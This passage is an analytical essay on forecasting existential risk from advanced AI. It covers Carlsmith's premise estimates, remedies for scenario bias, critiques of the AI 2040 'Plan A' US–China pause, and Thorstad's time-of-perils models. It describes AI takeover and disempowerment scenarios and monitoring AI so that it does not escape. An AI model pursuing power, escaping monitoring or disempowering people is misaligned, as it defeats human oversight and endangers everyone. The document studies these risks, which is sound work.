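| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 80% | 95% |
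| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

Lifland's total probability is about six times Carlsmith's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the third, fourth and fifth premises, and none comes from their estimates of when the technology will arrive.

Soares's numbers came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, even though he was on guard against the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's came to about 5% in both versions, but this is weak evidence that he avoided the problem, because he deliberately made them agree.

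Soares suggested breaking survival, rather than catastrophe, into a chain of conditions that must all hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for example, and people might manage in less than 20 years.

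I think Carlsmith has the better of this particular exchange, because whether something is a chain is a fact about the world.

Three things must all happen for a shark to eat a lottery winner during a thunderstorm, however anyone phrases it. He had also warned that reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that estimating the risk at 5% means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed like a lot of confidence. This is a fair point against anyone who chose 5% because it sounded modest. But people are often right to be 95% confident that a specific thing won't happen, so the objection doesn't show that 5% is too low.

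The fifth premise shows how much a shared cause can matter. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising its probability, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to go on to take over. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would have doubled the total to about 10%.

Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain could drop them, and Carlsmith's other four numbers would multiply to about 10%. But those numbers were his guesses for a world that might have had until 2070 to prepare. If the systems arrive decades earlier, researchers will have less time to make them safe, so his number for the third premise should probably rise too.

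Other reviewers disagreed far more than these three. Garfinkel's estimate was 0.4%, and Thorstad's was 0.00002%, mainly because Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. In the flood and Poland experiments, adding a cause raised estimates by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4, whereas Soares's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's. Correcting for the conjunction fallacy would therefore remove very little of the disagreement.

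### Remedies

Writing several scenarios can reduce the tendency to believe any one of them too readily. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained one possible outcome came to think it more likely, and that explaining a second, different outcome reduced this bias. In studies of business students in the early 1990s, Paul Schoemaker found that scenarios generally led them to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement for people who start out overconfident. He suggested that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, since the detail that makes an unfamiliar future too believable also stops people from ignoring it.

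Using several scenarios doesn't always help, though. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn officials about anchoring, in which a first estimate or story becomes the basis for every later one. The danger is greatest with a single scenario, but decision-makers often fix on one even when they have several. Montgomery and Nelson cite a claim that in 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. A planner could have read dozens of these without considering how a war might start by accident. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning counters anchoring and tunnel vision.

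Tetlock's results and Hirt and Markman's can both be right because they measured different things. A second story can stop people from overlooking alternatives to the first, while the total probability they give all the stories still rises too high. Planners can correct the total by scaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. If an official gives five futures 40%, 35%, 30%, 25% and 20%, the total is 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 gives about 27%, 23%, 20%, 17% and 13%. This still leaves no room for a future nobody has described, so the official should also estimate the probability of "none of these".

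It also seems sensible to estimate probabilities before reading a scenario as well as after. A forecaster can write down the chance of a diplomatic break, read the scenario about Poland, and then estimate the chance again. If her estimate rises, she should be able to say what she learned. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on long-range scenarios, but related experiments are encouraging. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on sequences of coloured dice rolls, and 65% of those playing for real money chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, and so could not be more likely to appear. When other students saw the arguments for each choice written out, 76% recognized the correct one. A similar argument worked much less well in a problem about a person's character, which suggests that people find it harder to see that added detail can't raise a probability when they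 are judging a story rather than dice.

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that an author's friends share. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it. His reviewers made it much clearer where people disagreed, but they didn't converge, and most of them worked from his six premises. Asking reviewers to write their own premises before reading the author's would better test whether his are the right ones. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone, but their questions were settled within months.

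The last remedy is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007. Before starting a project, the team imagines that the project has failed completely, and everyone writes down reasons why. This lets people who would feel disloyal criticizing the plan raise problems without seeming to oppose it. For the asteroid mission, someone might write that two governments each assumed the other was building the rocket.

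Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He based this on 1989 experiments by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues, who measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind. They had no way to check whether the reasons were right, so the experiments don't show that people became more accurate. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, lowered the students' confidence in it more than other methods did, including simply listing its weaknesses. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, which is common but not universal.

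A premortem produces a list of ways a plan could fail. Tversky and Koehler's students judged causes of death more common when they considered them one by one, so a team that has just thought of 20 reasons for failure will probably overestimate the chance of failing. The team would do better to use the list to improve the plan, and to ask somebody who wasn't in the room to estimate the probability of failure.

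## Testing hopeful plans for advanced AI by writing them out

Supporters of a policy can also do the opposite of a premortem and try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, proposed this test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025. The group thought many proposals for handling AGI would fail it.

At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a government in the story would gain a lot by breaking a treaty and is able to break it, but keeps it anyway, the writer has to change the story or explain why the government holds back.

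Scenario planners explore several futures, but someone who uses scenario scrutiny already has a plan and looks for a believable future in which it works. The team compares this to bidding for a building contract, where a construction firm has to submit a blueprint, a budget and structural calculations. These don't guarantee the firm the contract, but they let the client reject unrealistic bids early.

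### Six faults in a plan

The team lists six faults that a writer can find this way, using deliberately simple examples.

Few people would object to a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI, but anyone who writes it out as a story has to decide which countries take part, who owns the computers and what happens when the members disagree. Answering these questions improves the proposal. A supporter who can't answer them has only an appeal to popular values, which the team calls an applause light.

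Writing out a plan can expose a bad analogy that is otherwise hard to notice. Politicians propose retraining people who lose their jobs to AI, because workers replaced by earlier machines found other jobs. Those machines couldn't do the jobs the workers moved into, but AGI could. If AI can do all office work, office workers might move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human being. Someone writing out this scenario has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon AI will design robots that can do the manual ones.

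This result depends on which future the writer chooses. A supporter of retraining could pass the test by writing about a future like the British government's Augmented Growth scenario. The argument would then be about how likely that future is, which the team would count as progress.

The third fault is failing to think through a goal's consequences. Many people want America to beat China in a race to AGI. The writer Gwern, whom the team quotes, asks what America would do after winning. If it had a year before China caught up, it could sabotage Chinese computers, ask the United Nations to ban rival systems, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth. A strategy that ends with winning doesn't choose among these very different policies, some of which could start a war.

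Plans can also depend on optimistic assumptions, especially about incentives. Someone who writes that several countries sign an agreement on AI safety may forget that those countries would otherwise be racing each other and are probably looking for a way out of the agreement. Readers can test such a story by asking what would happen if making AI safe were much harder than the author expects, or if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

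The fifth fault is inconsistency, either between two parts of a plan or between the plan and its author's predictions. The next section describes an example the team found in its own work.

Finally, a policy can miss the main problem. Liability law would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI system that makes its research 50 times faster but may not share the company's goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain could lose control of the system if it keeps using it, but the rival takes the lead if it stops. Liability for damages does little to resolve this dilemma.

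Liability could still help if the main danger is people misusing AI and the courts still work. For a modest policy like this one, the team suggests writing a story in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely the story is and how contrived the plot had to be.

One reader thought the equilibrium question was useless for a country led by someone like President Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the reader to follow ego or whim. The team had already accepted that actors make mistakes and fail to coordinate, but wanted authors to state the reason. So a president in the story could abandon a treaty because Xi Jinping had insulted him. But an author who allows whims can also invent one whenever it would help the plan succeed.

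### A pause nobody could check

The team's example of an inconsistency is good evidence that writing out a plan can change it. In the story that became *AI 2040*, the writers wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Each government would want to verify that the other had stopped, but much of the technology for doing so didn't exist.

Some invented numbers show why checking matters. Say each country gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly continues while the other pauses gets 4, and the other gets 0. Without inspections, each country does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, after which both countries race. Cheating on a country that has paused is then worth

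4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

The expected value of cheating is less than 3, the value of keeping the agreement, when the chance of being caught, *p*, is above one third. But if a secret project could make its owner the dominant world power, undetected cheating might be worth 10 instead of 4. Inspectors would then need a better than 78% chance of catching it.

The writers had wrongly assumed that the two rivals could make a robust agreement by that point in the story. They could have moved the pause later, but AI would then have passed the level at which they wanted to stop. Instead, they went back and added a crash programme to develop the inspection technology, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

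This also changed the team's real-world priorities. Governments may not be ready to negotiate for years, but if the technology has to exist before they can make a robust agreement, somebody should start developing it now. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and says he recently recommended grants to organizations working on it.

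Adding a crash programme to a story is much easier than running one. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that, by the AI 2040 project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist, and core work on them is behind schedule or hasn't begun. In the story, governments go from early prototypes to a nearly complete count of the world's AI chips in about three years. This rapid progress makes the story consistent, but the plan still depends on somebody doing the work.

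### The chain of events in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the largest attempt at scenario scrutiny so far. The AI Futures Project wrote it to test its own recommendations, and admitted that this would invite criticism. The group thinks the method is rare because testing a policy you favour may reveal problems with it, while testing a rival's is a lot of work for little gain.

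In the story, the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030, but governments delay it until 2040:

1. AI alarms the American government in the late 2020s, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing.
2. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
3. They trace about 98.5% of the existing chips, using sales records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide.
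4. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other country can visit.
5. In the early 2030s they let companies build more capable AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together.
6. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use these systems to research how to make AI safe.
7. Around 2040 people give AI systems they trust the final say over dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

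The plan focuses on chips because the most advanced AI needs so many of them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train it has doubled about every six months for the past decade. Only a few companies can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them.

The missing 1.5% is a weak point. The authors assume that China hides as many chips as it can and uses them to develop dangerous military AI. They calculate that this project would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

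Thomas Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the plan, estimates in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the final, rapid stage of AI development about 6 times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same pattern holds for larger cuts, a secret project with a hundredth of the leading project's computing power would be 6 × 6 = 36 times slower. A year's work for the leading project would take the secret one 36 years, or about 12 at the low end of the range.

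But no single company has all the world's chips. If the leading company had 10% of them, a secret project with 1% would have a tenth of that company's computing power, and the year's work would take only 6 years. This calculation is much cruder than the team's own model, and the team also expects governments to get better at detecting secret projects. Still, Larsen acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. The story depends on the estimate because it needs 11 years between the deal and superintelligence.

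The authors don't recommend waiting much longer, mainly because they expect the deal to collapse eventually. Friedman reports that they put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of the deal lasting 50 years would be 0.52⁵, or about 4%. Technical progress is another problem, because once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors will have far too many places to check.

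### What the authors argue and what they assume

Plan A is a recommendation, so it doesn't have to show that America will adopt it. But it does present the effects of adopting it as predictions. Alexander explains that the scenario follows the rule that America has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to.

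| Part of the story | Basis |
|---|---|
| America decides to seek a deal | Assumed |
| China agrees | Argued from China's interests |
| The two countries find about 98.5% of existing chips | Estimated, assuming that America does its part well |
| A secret project needs more than a decade | Estimated with a model |
| America keeps making good choices until 2040 | Assumed |
| AI systems do useful safety research without escaping | Argued from limits on what they can do and constant monitoring |

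The supplement on secret projects, as quoted by a reader of Larsen's post, estimates with an 80% range that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power from existing chips without America getting clear evidence. This estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that America carries out the policy competently. The hidden share could be larger if China started earlier or American inspectors were slow to organize.

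Assuming that America adopts the plan is a reasonable way to find out whether it would work, just as an engineer can test a bridge design before the city agrees to pay for it. But America would have to keep to the deal through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, while a city usually has to approve a bridge only once. A candidate might win votes by promising to leave the deal and let American companies race ahead. By their own standard, the authors need to explain why no candidate does this successfully.

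The story's dates also no longer fit the forecasts of two of its authors, Lifland and Halstead. The deal comes in 2029, but since November 2026 they have expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The authors had said they wanted something like Plan A soon because they didn't know how much time was left. A revised story would need an earlier deal or an explanation of how the two countries get from 2027 to 2029 without one.

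### Would America and China agree?

Friedman mainly objects that authors can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. He thinks they confuse a shared interest with a bargain both sides would accept. China would get access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, but those concessions could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to China like containment. He also doubts a president could push a deal through, since Congress controls spending, private companies own the data centres and the Senate has to approve treaties.

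*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects many responses to the plan. Mowshowitz agrees that finding terms both sides could accept would be difficult, but replies that many agreements look impossible until governments sign them. His example is COVID-19, when governments adopted lockdowns and enormous cash payments that would have seemed absurd a few months earlier. This shows that politics can change quickly in an emergency, but not that it would change in the direction Plan A needs, since a frightened government might decide to race faster.

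The plan also relies on China realizing that it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that America leads by about eight months in AI models, but points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. China may therefore see no need for such an intrusive agreement. One of Plan A's authors conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that America would then have more reason to want a deal.

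### Who would own the AI companies?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, criticized Plan A as "de facto" nationalization and thought it underestimated the danger of giving governments so much power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that AI companies stay private in the story, and that an American president can already commandeer a company or block the release of its models. It also calls for companies to publish their AI research, so that the public can check why regulators ban something. A commenter objected that a president who uses these existing powers loses a lot of political support and might be overruled in court.

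A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch announcement had nearly the opposite complaint. In the story, both candidates in the 2028 election try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. The reader expected one of them to promise to take over the AI companies, because the companies are unpopular and the promise is simple. The reader was surprised that the authors hadn't considered this.

The reply to Krier makes this omission harder to defend. If a president already has the legal power to take control of the companies, and could win votes by using it, the story should include a reason why no president does. There may be a good one; for instance, the government might need the companies' staff, who could resign. But the story would have to include that reason and show what followed from it.

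### Would cheating pay?

The authors estimate that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of success, and conclude that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would benefit from signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project failed.

This is a good reason for China to sign, but a weaker reason for it to cheat, because America slows down whether or not China cheats. To decide whether to cheat, China would have to compare cheating with keeping the agreement. It might still want a secret project as insurance, in case America was cheating too or the deal collapsed. The paper's estimate of 48% suggests this insurance could be attractive.

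To discourage cheating, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could destroy the other's. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar gives a clear signal that missiles are on the way. No such signal exists for a dangerous advance in AI, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Friedman adds that a government might strike first in a crisis because it feared losing its chance.

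The same critic found another gap in the story. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want a ban. The president phones Xi Jinping, they bargain and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The critic asked whether the plan was to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and what rules would settle such disputes.

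One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better idea, and thought even their loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. The reply doesn't fill the gap, but the exchange supports writing scenarios. Someone who had only called for "international coordination on AI" would not have had to describe the phone call, so critics would have had less to object to.

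### The price of monitoring

The critic also objected that governments could use the monitoring system to read what people type into AI systems. The plan reserves some computing power for private use, but nothing in it stops governments from taking that privacy away. One author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives.

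In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander addresses a possible loophole. Someone could try to train a powerful AI on ordinary phones and computers. Plan A estimates that this would take 5 to 10% of all such devices in the world, and Alexander thinks no government could organize that many in secret. But Plan A acknowledges that the loophole could become a real problem if people own many more devices in the future.

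The plan's downsides also depend on whether superintelligence is coming. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if it isn't, slowing AI down would delay useful inventions for no reason. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team were "not exactly de-growthers", and their story includes very fast economic growth, but that growth comes from AI as capable as the best human experts. If AI were much less useful than that, people would have accepted the monitoring and got little in return.

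Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds he lives in. Mowshowitz quotes his suggestion that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. The proposal resembles the adaptive plan for the Thames. Mowshowitz liked it but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people had already passed many supposed red lines with little thought.

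### How much a successful story proves

Krier also distrusts the method itself. He thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that a lot of detail can create a false sense of coherence. The authors replied that designing such a scenario is very difficult, because ideas they liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. Both points seem right. Authors can't combine whatever ideas they like, as the problem with the pause showed, but they can remove many difficulties by assuming that one of the two main governments makes only good choices.

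Authors can also pass the test by changing the story to avoid a problem. If they need inspection technology by 2029, they can add a crash programme in 2027. Readers can judge whether such a repair is realistic by asking who would do the work, how long it would take and whether anyone has begun. A repair that nobody can start on, such as a wiser president, should count for less than one that engineers can work on now.

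The AI Futures Project named four drawbacks of the method before it published Plan A. The first was that readers can't tell from a scenario which details its authors are confident about or which ones matter, so debates can get stuck on trivia. Stating the odds in the story would be awkward, as in a sentence saying that "with 38% probability" America nationalizes AGI. Plan A had this problem. Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the plan, complained in a critique called "Selective Optimism" that it was hard to tell the authors' goals from details they had included for realism. The authors published a separate list of assumptions, but admitted that they wished they had done better.

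The second drawback is that a scenario takes longer to read. A busy official can read a few principles quickly, but Mowshowitz expected that most people who discussed Plan A would not read it. He quotes an Axios reporter who summarized its advice as "slow everything down", which omits that companies in the plan keep building more capable AI until the mid-2030s.

Writing a scenario can also make its writers too confident, because they may not notice the parts they have glossed over. The team recommends outside reviewers, and Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A shows how they can help. In that plan, countries build an enormous number of chips but limit what companies may do with them. Davidson called the chips "dry tinder", because if the deal broke down, companies could quickly use them all to race towards superintelligence. Larsen now wants somebody to write a version that limits the number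 of chips instead.

The fourth drawback, perhaps the biggest in the team's view, is becoming too attached to one scenario, partly because imagining events makes them seem more likely. According to Friedman, the individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They recommend choosing policies that would also work in other futures. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, thinks Plan A does fairly well on this, because inspections and openness would help even if governments carried out only part of the plan.

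A plausible story therefore isn't enough to justify a plan. It shows that the plan could work in at least one future, but a rival plan might work in more of them or cost less. The story may also be weakest near its end. Nate Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written. He thinks people who use AI to research AI safety are likely to reach wrong answers and carry on anyway. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the story suggests handing control to AI will go well, though its authors seem careful not to call the decision wise.

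Plan A asks critics to compare it with other real plans, not with a vague hope that everything will be fine. This is fair, but hard to do while the other plans have so little detail. In July 2026 Larsen wrote that nobody had publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. He wanted detailed scenarios for an indefinite halt, for strict regulation in America before any deal with China, for treaties limiting the number of chips, and for a single international project to build advanced AI. Supporters of a halt would have to explain how an agreement could last for decades, and supporters of an international project would have to decide who controls what it builds.

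## Testing the hope that the far future will be safe

Plan A's main story ends in 2040, but longtermists care mostly about what happens after that. Many of them expect existential risk to fall to a very low level and stay there. Some are reassured that humanity could rebuild after a collapse, or hope that people will work out what they value before they settle the galaxy. We can ask what would cause each step in these futures, when it would happen and what could stop it, even though nobody can write a plausible month-by-month history of the year 2400.

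### Why pessimists need the danger to end

People often treat a high estimate of existential risk, such as Ord's one in six for this century, as a reason to put preventing extinction above everything else. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that high estimates usually weaken the case. He starts from a model of Ord's with three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. The risk, *r*, is the same in every century. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

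*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

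*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If a 20% risk is cut by a tenth, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries. The original level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk gains as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger reduction protects a shorter future.

The result is very different if humanity is living through a time of perils, meaning that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose it is 20% in this century and the next, then 0.01% forever. The safe future is worth 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,999 centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gets that century plus an 80% chance of the next one and the safe future beyond:

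1 + 0.8 × (1 + 9,999) = 8,001 centuries.

The same cut still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but the gain is now 0.02 × 8,001, or about 160 centuries. That is 1,600 times the earlier figure, entirely because risk later falls.

The table shows the gain from the same cut, in centuries, for different assumptions about that fall.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
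|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the danger must end soon, and the remaining risk must be tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

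Thorstad's conclusion also depends on how much future centuries are worth. When he modelled their value as growing with the square or the cube of time, with a constant 20% risk, the 10% cut gained 4.5 or 60.5 centuries respectively. A commenter on his 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought even this was far too low. Because humanity uses only a tiny share of the Sun's energy, the commenter suggested that a century of the far future could be worth at least a billion times as much as this one.

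A large rise in the value of future centuries would change the answer even if the danger never ended. Suppose the value of a century jumps a billionfold after 2,000 years. At a constant 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 1.15% chance of lasting that long, and its future after that point would be worth 4 billion present centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of lasting that long by a fortieth, which gains more than a million centuries. Thorstad replied that even an enormous value may not justify the effort if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it, and invited the commenter to build a proper model. He is right that somebody should, because this assumption can matter as much as the time of perils.

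### What would make the risk fall

Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has made it easier for people to destroy themselves. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. A fall from 20% to 0.01% would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

One suggestion is that settling other planets will make humanity safer, because an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two of them in quick succession. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, so removing every natural danger would hardly change his estimate of the total risk. He is much more worried about engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, which could spread from one planet to another. Thorstad doubts that a small colony on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements several light years apart might have years of warning, but they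 probably won't exist for millennia.

In the discussion of the 2022 post, one commenter defended settlements closer to Earth, arguing that a Mars colony would have airlocks and constant monitoring, and that the number of settlements might double every century. Thorstad agreed that this would help a great deal with disasters short of extinction, but he thought pessimists about extinction had something worse in mind, such as a virus that infects everybody before it makes anyone ill.

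If the number of settlements did double every century, there would be more than ten in four centuries, which is soon enough. Ten settlements with independent risks of 20% would have only a 1 in 10 million chance of all dying in the same century. But if one danger, such as a hostile AI, had a 1% chance per century of reaching and destroying them all, the total risk couldn't fall below 1%, and the gain in the table would be at most 1.6 centuries. Settling space therefore works only if something else has already dealt with the risks that can spread to every settlement.

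Others expect people and their institutions to become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so quickly or how it would reduce the risk. He considers greater unity as one possible way. A country with 5% of the world's people that began to care equally about everyone would have twenty times as many people to protect. Even if this cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% per century, the risk would still be 1% per century. Governments could also become more patient, such as by appointing commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

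In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, proposed a more definite cause. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In his economic model,

risk = constant × *C*^ε ÷ *H*^β,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. If both are 1, a society that triples its consumption and produces 30 times as much safety cuts its risk to a tenth. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while, perhaps for centuries, and then falls towards zero.

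Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, not consumption. Safety research can create risks, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The result assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. The gain also depends on how soon the danger ends, falling from 160 to about 27 if it lasts ten centuries instead of two.

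Thorstad set aside the argument that AI will end the danger, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. Several of his critics consider it the strongest reason to expect the danger to end. The forum's entry on the *Time of perils* credits Carl Shulman, who works on existential risk, with a list of reasons the risk could approach zero. The list includes cheap detection of pathogens and factories that can supply a region on their own. Shulman also expected AI that shares human goals to block AI that doesn't, and suggested that AI police might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

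This has a clear cause, could happen this century, and covers pandemics and war as well as AI. But it requires developers to succeed at a task that pessimists expect them to fail. Plan A's handover to trusted AI systems is an attempt to describe how they might succeed. The police would also have to take orders from someone, and a tyrant could use them to stay in power for just as long.

### How sure the critics have to be

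Shulman argued that defenders don't need to be confident in any of this. He thought humanity was more than 50% likely to reach a safe and stable state, and said that Thorstad's conclusion required near certainty that it would not. In the example above, a 50% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries makes the 10% cut worth about 80 centuries. A 10% chance makes it worth 16 centuries, and a 1% chance makes it worth 1.7, which is still 17 times its value if the risk never falls.

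Mathers (2025) asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether leading longtermists had ever answered Thorstad, and a reader pointed to Shulman's comment. Another reader wondered why people who are pessimistic about AI alignment, and so can't count on AI to end the danger, don't donate to global health instead. One possible answer, based on the figures above, is that even a small chance of lasting safety can be worth a lot.

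In a podcast quoted in the same discussion, Thorstad replies that longtermists can't keep making this move. They begin by claiming that their causes are perhaps 10¹⁵ times better than the alternatives. When he argues that future populations will be smaller than they expect, they answer that he might be wrong, with a probability of perhaps 10⁻⁸. When he questions the time of perils, they say the same with a probability of 10⁻⁹. Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 10⁻¹⁷, which more than cancels the original advantage. The arithmetic is sound if the two doubts are independent, but the probabilities are extremely small. For anyone who thinks aligned AI has a 10% chance of making the world safe, the second doubt divides the advantage by ten instead of a billion.

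A commenter on the 2022 post gave another reason to reject the assumption of constant risk: a civilisation that has survived 79 centuries was probably safer all along than we thought, just as a team that keeps winning was probably better than its odds. This is true, but it helps the pessimists less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 40% in every century and a 50% chance that it is 0.01% in every century. The average risk this century is then about 20%, and the future is worth about 5,000 centuries on average. Multiplying a reduction of two percentage points by 5,000 gives a gain of 100 centuries, which is an overestimate.

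But in the dangerous world, the 10% cut adds four percentage points to the chance of surviving for 2.5 centuries, a gain of 0.1 centuries. In the safe world, it adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of surviving for 10,000 centuries, which is also a gain of 0.1 centuries, so the average gain is the same. Another commenter described this mistake as taking the reduction in risk from vulnerable worlds and the enormous future from invulnerable ones. The gain is large only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later.

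In the 2025 discussion, Vasco Grilo said he knew of no detailed model showing how much reducing near-term risk raises the chance of ever reaching safety. He suspected that most work to reduce that risk would only delay extinction slightly. The chain can represent part of his worry. If the worlds saved by reducing risk are unusually fragile, and face a 60% risk in the next century instead of 20%, the gain falls from 160 centuries to 80.

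### Whether survivors of a collapse would recover

Thorstad's model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, but a war or a pandemic could destroy civilisation without killing everyone. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined what might happen next in three cases. By collapse she meant that nearly all of the world's industrial food, water and power systems, along with its governments, stop working at once for more than six months.

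| Deaths at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None, as in a pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

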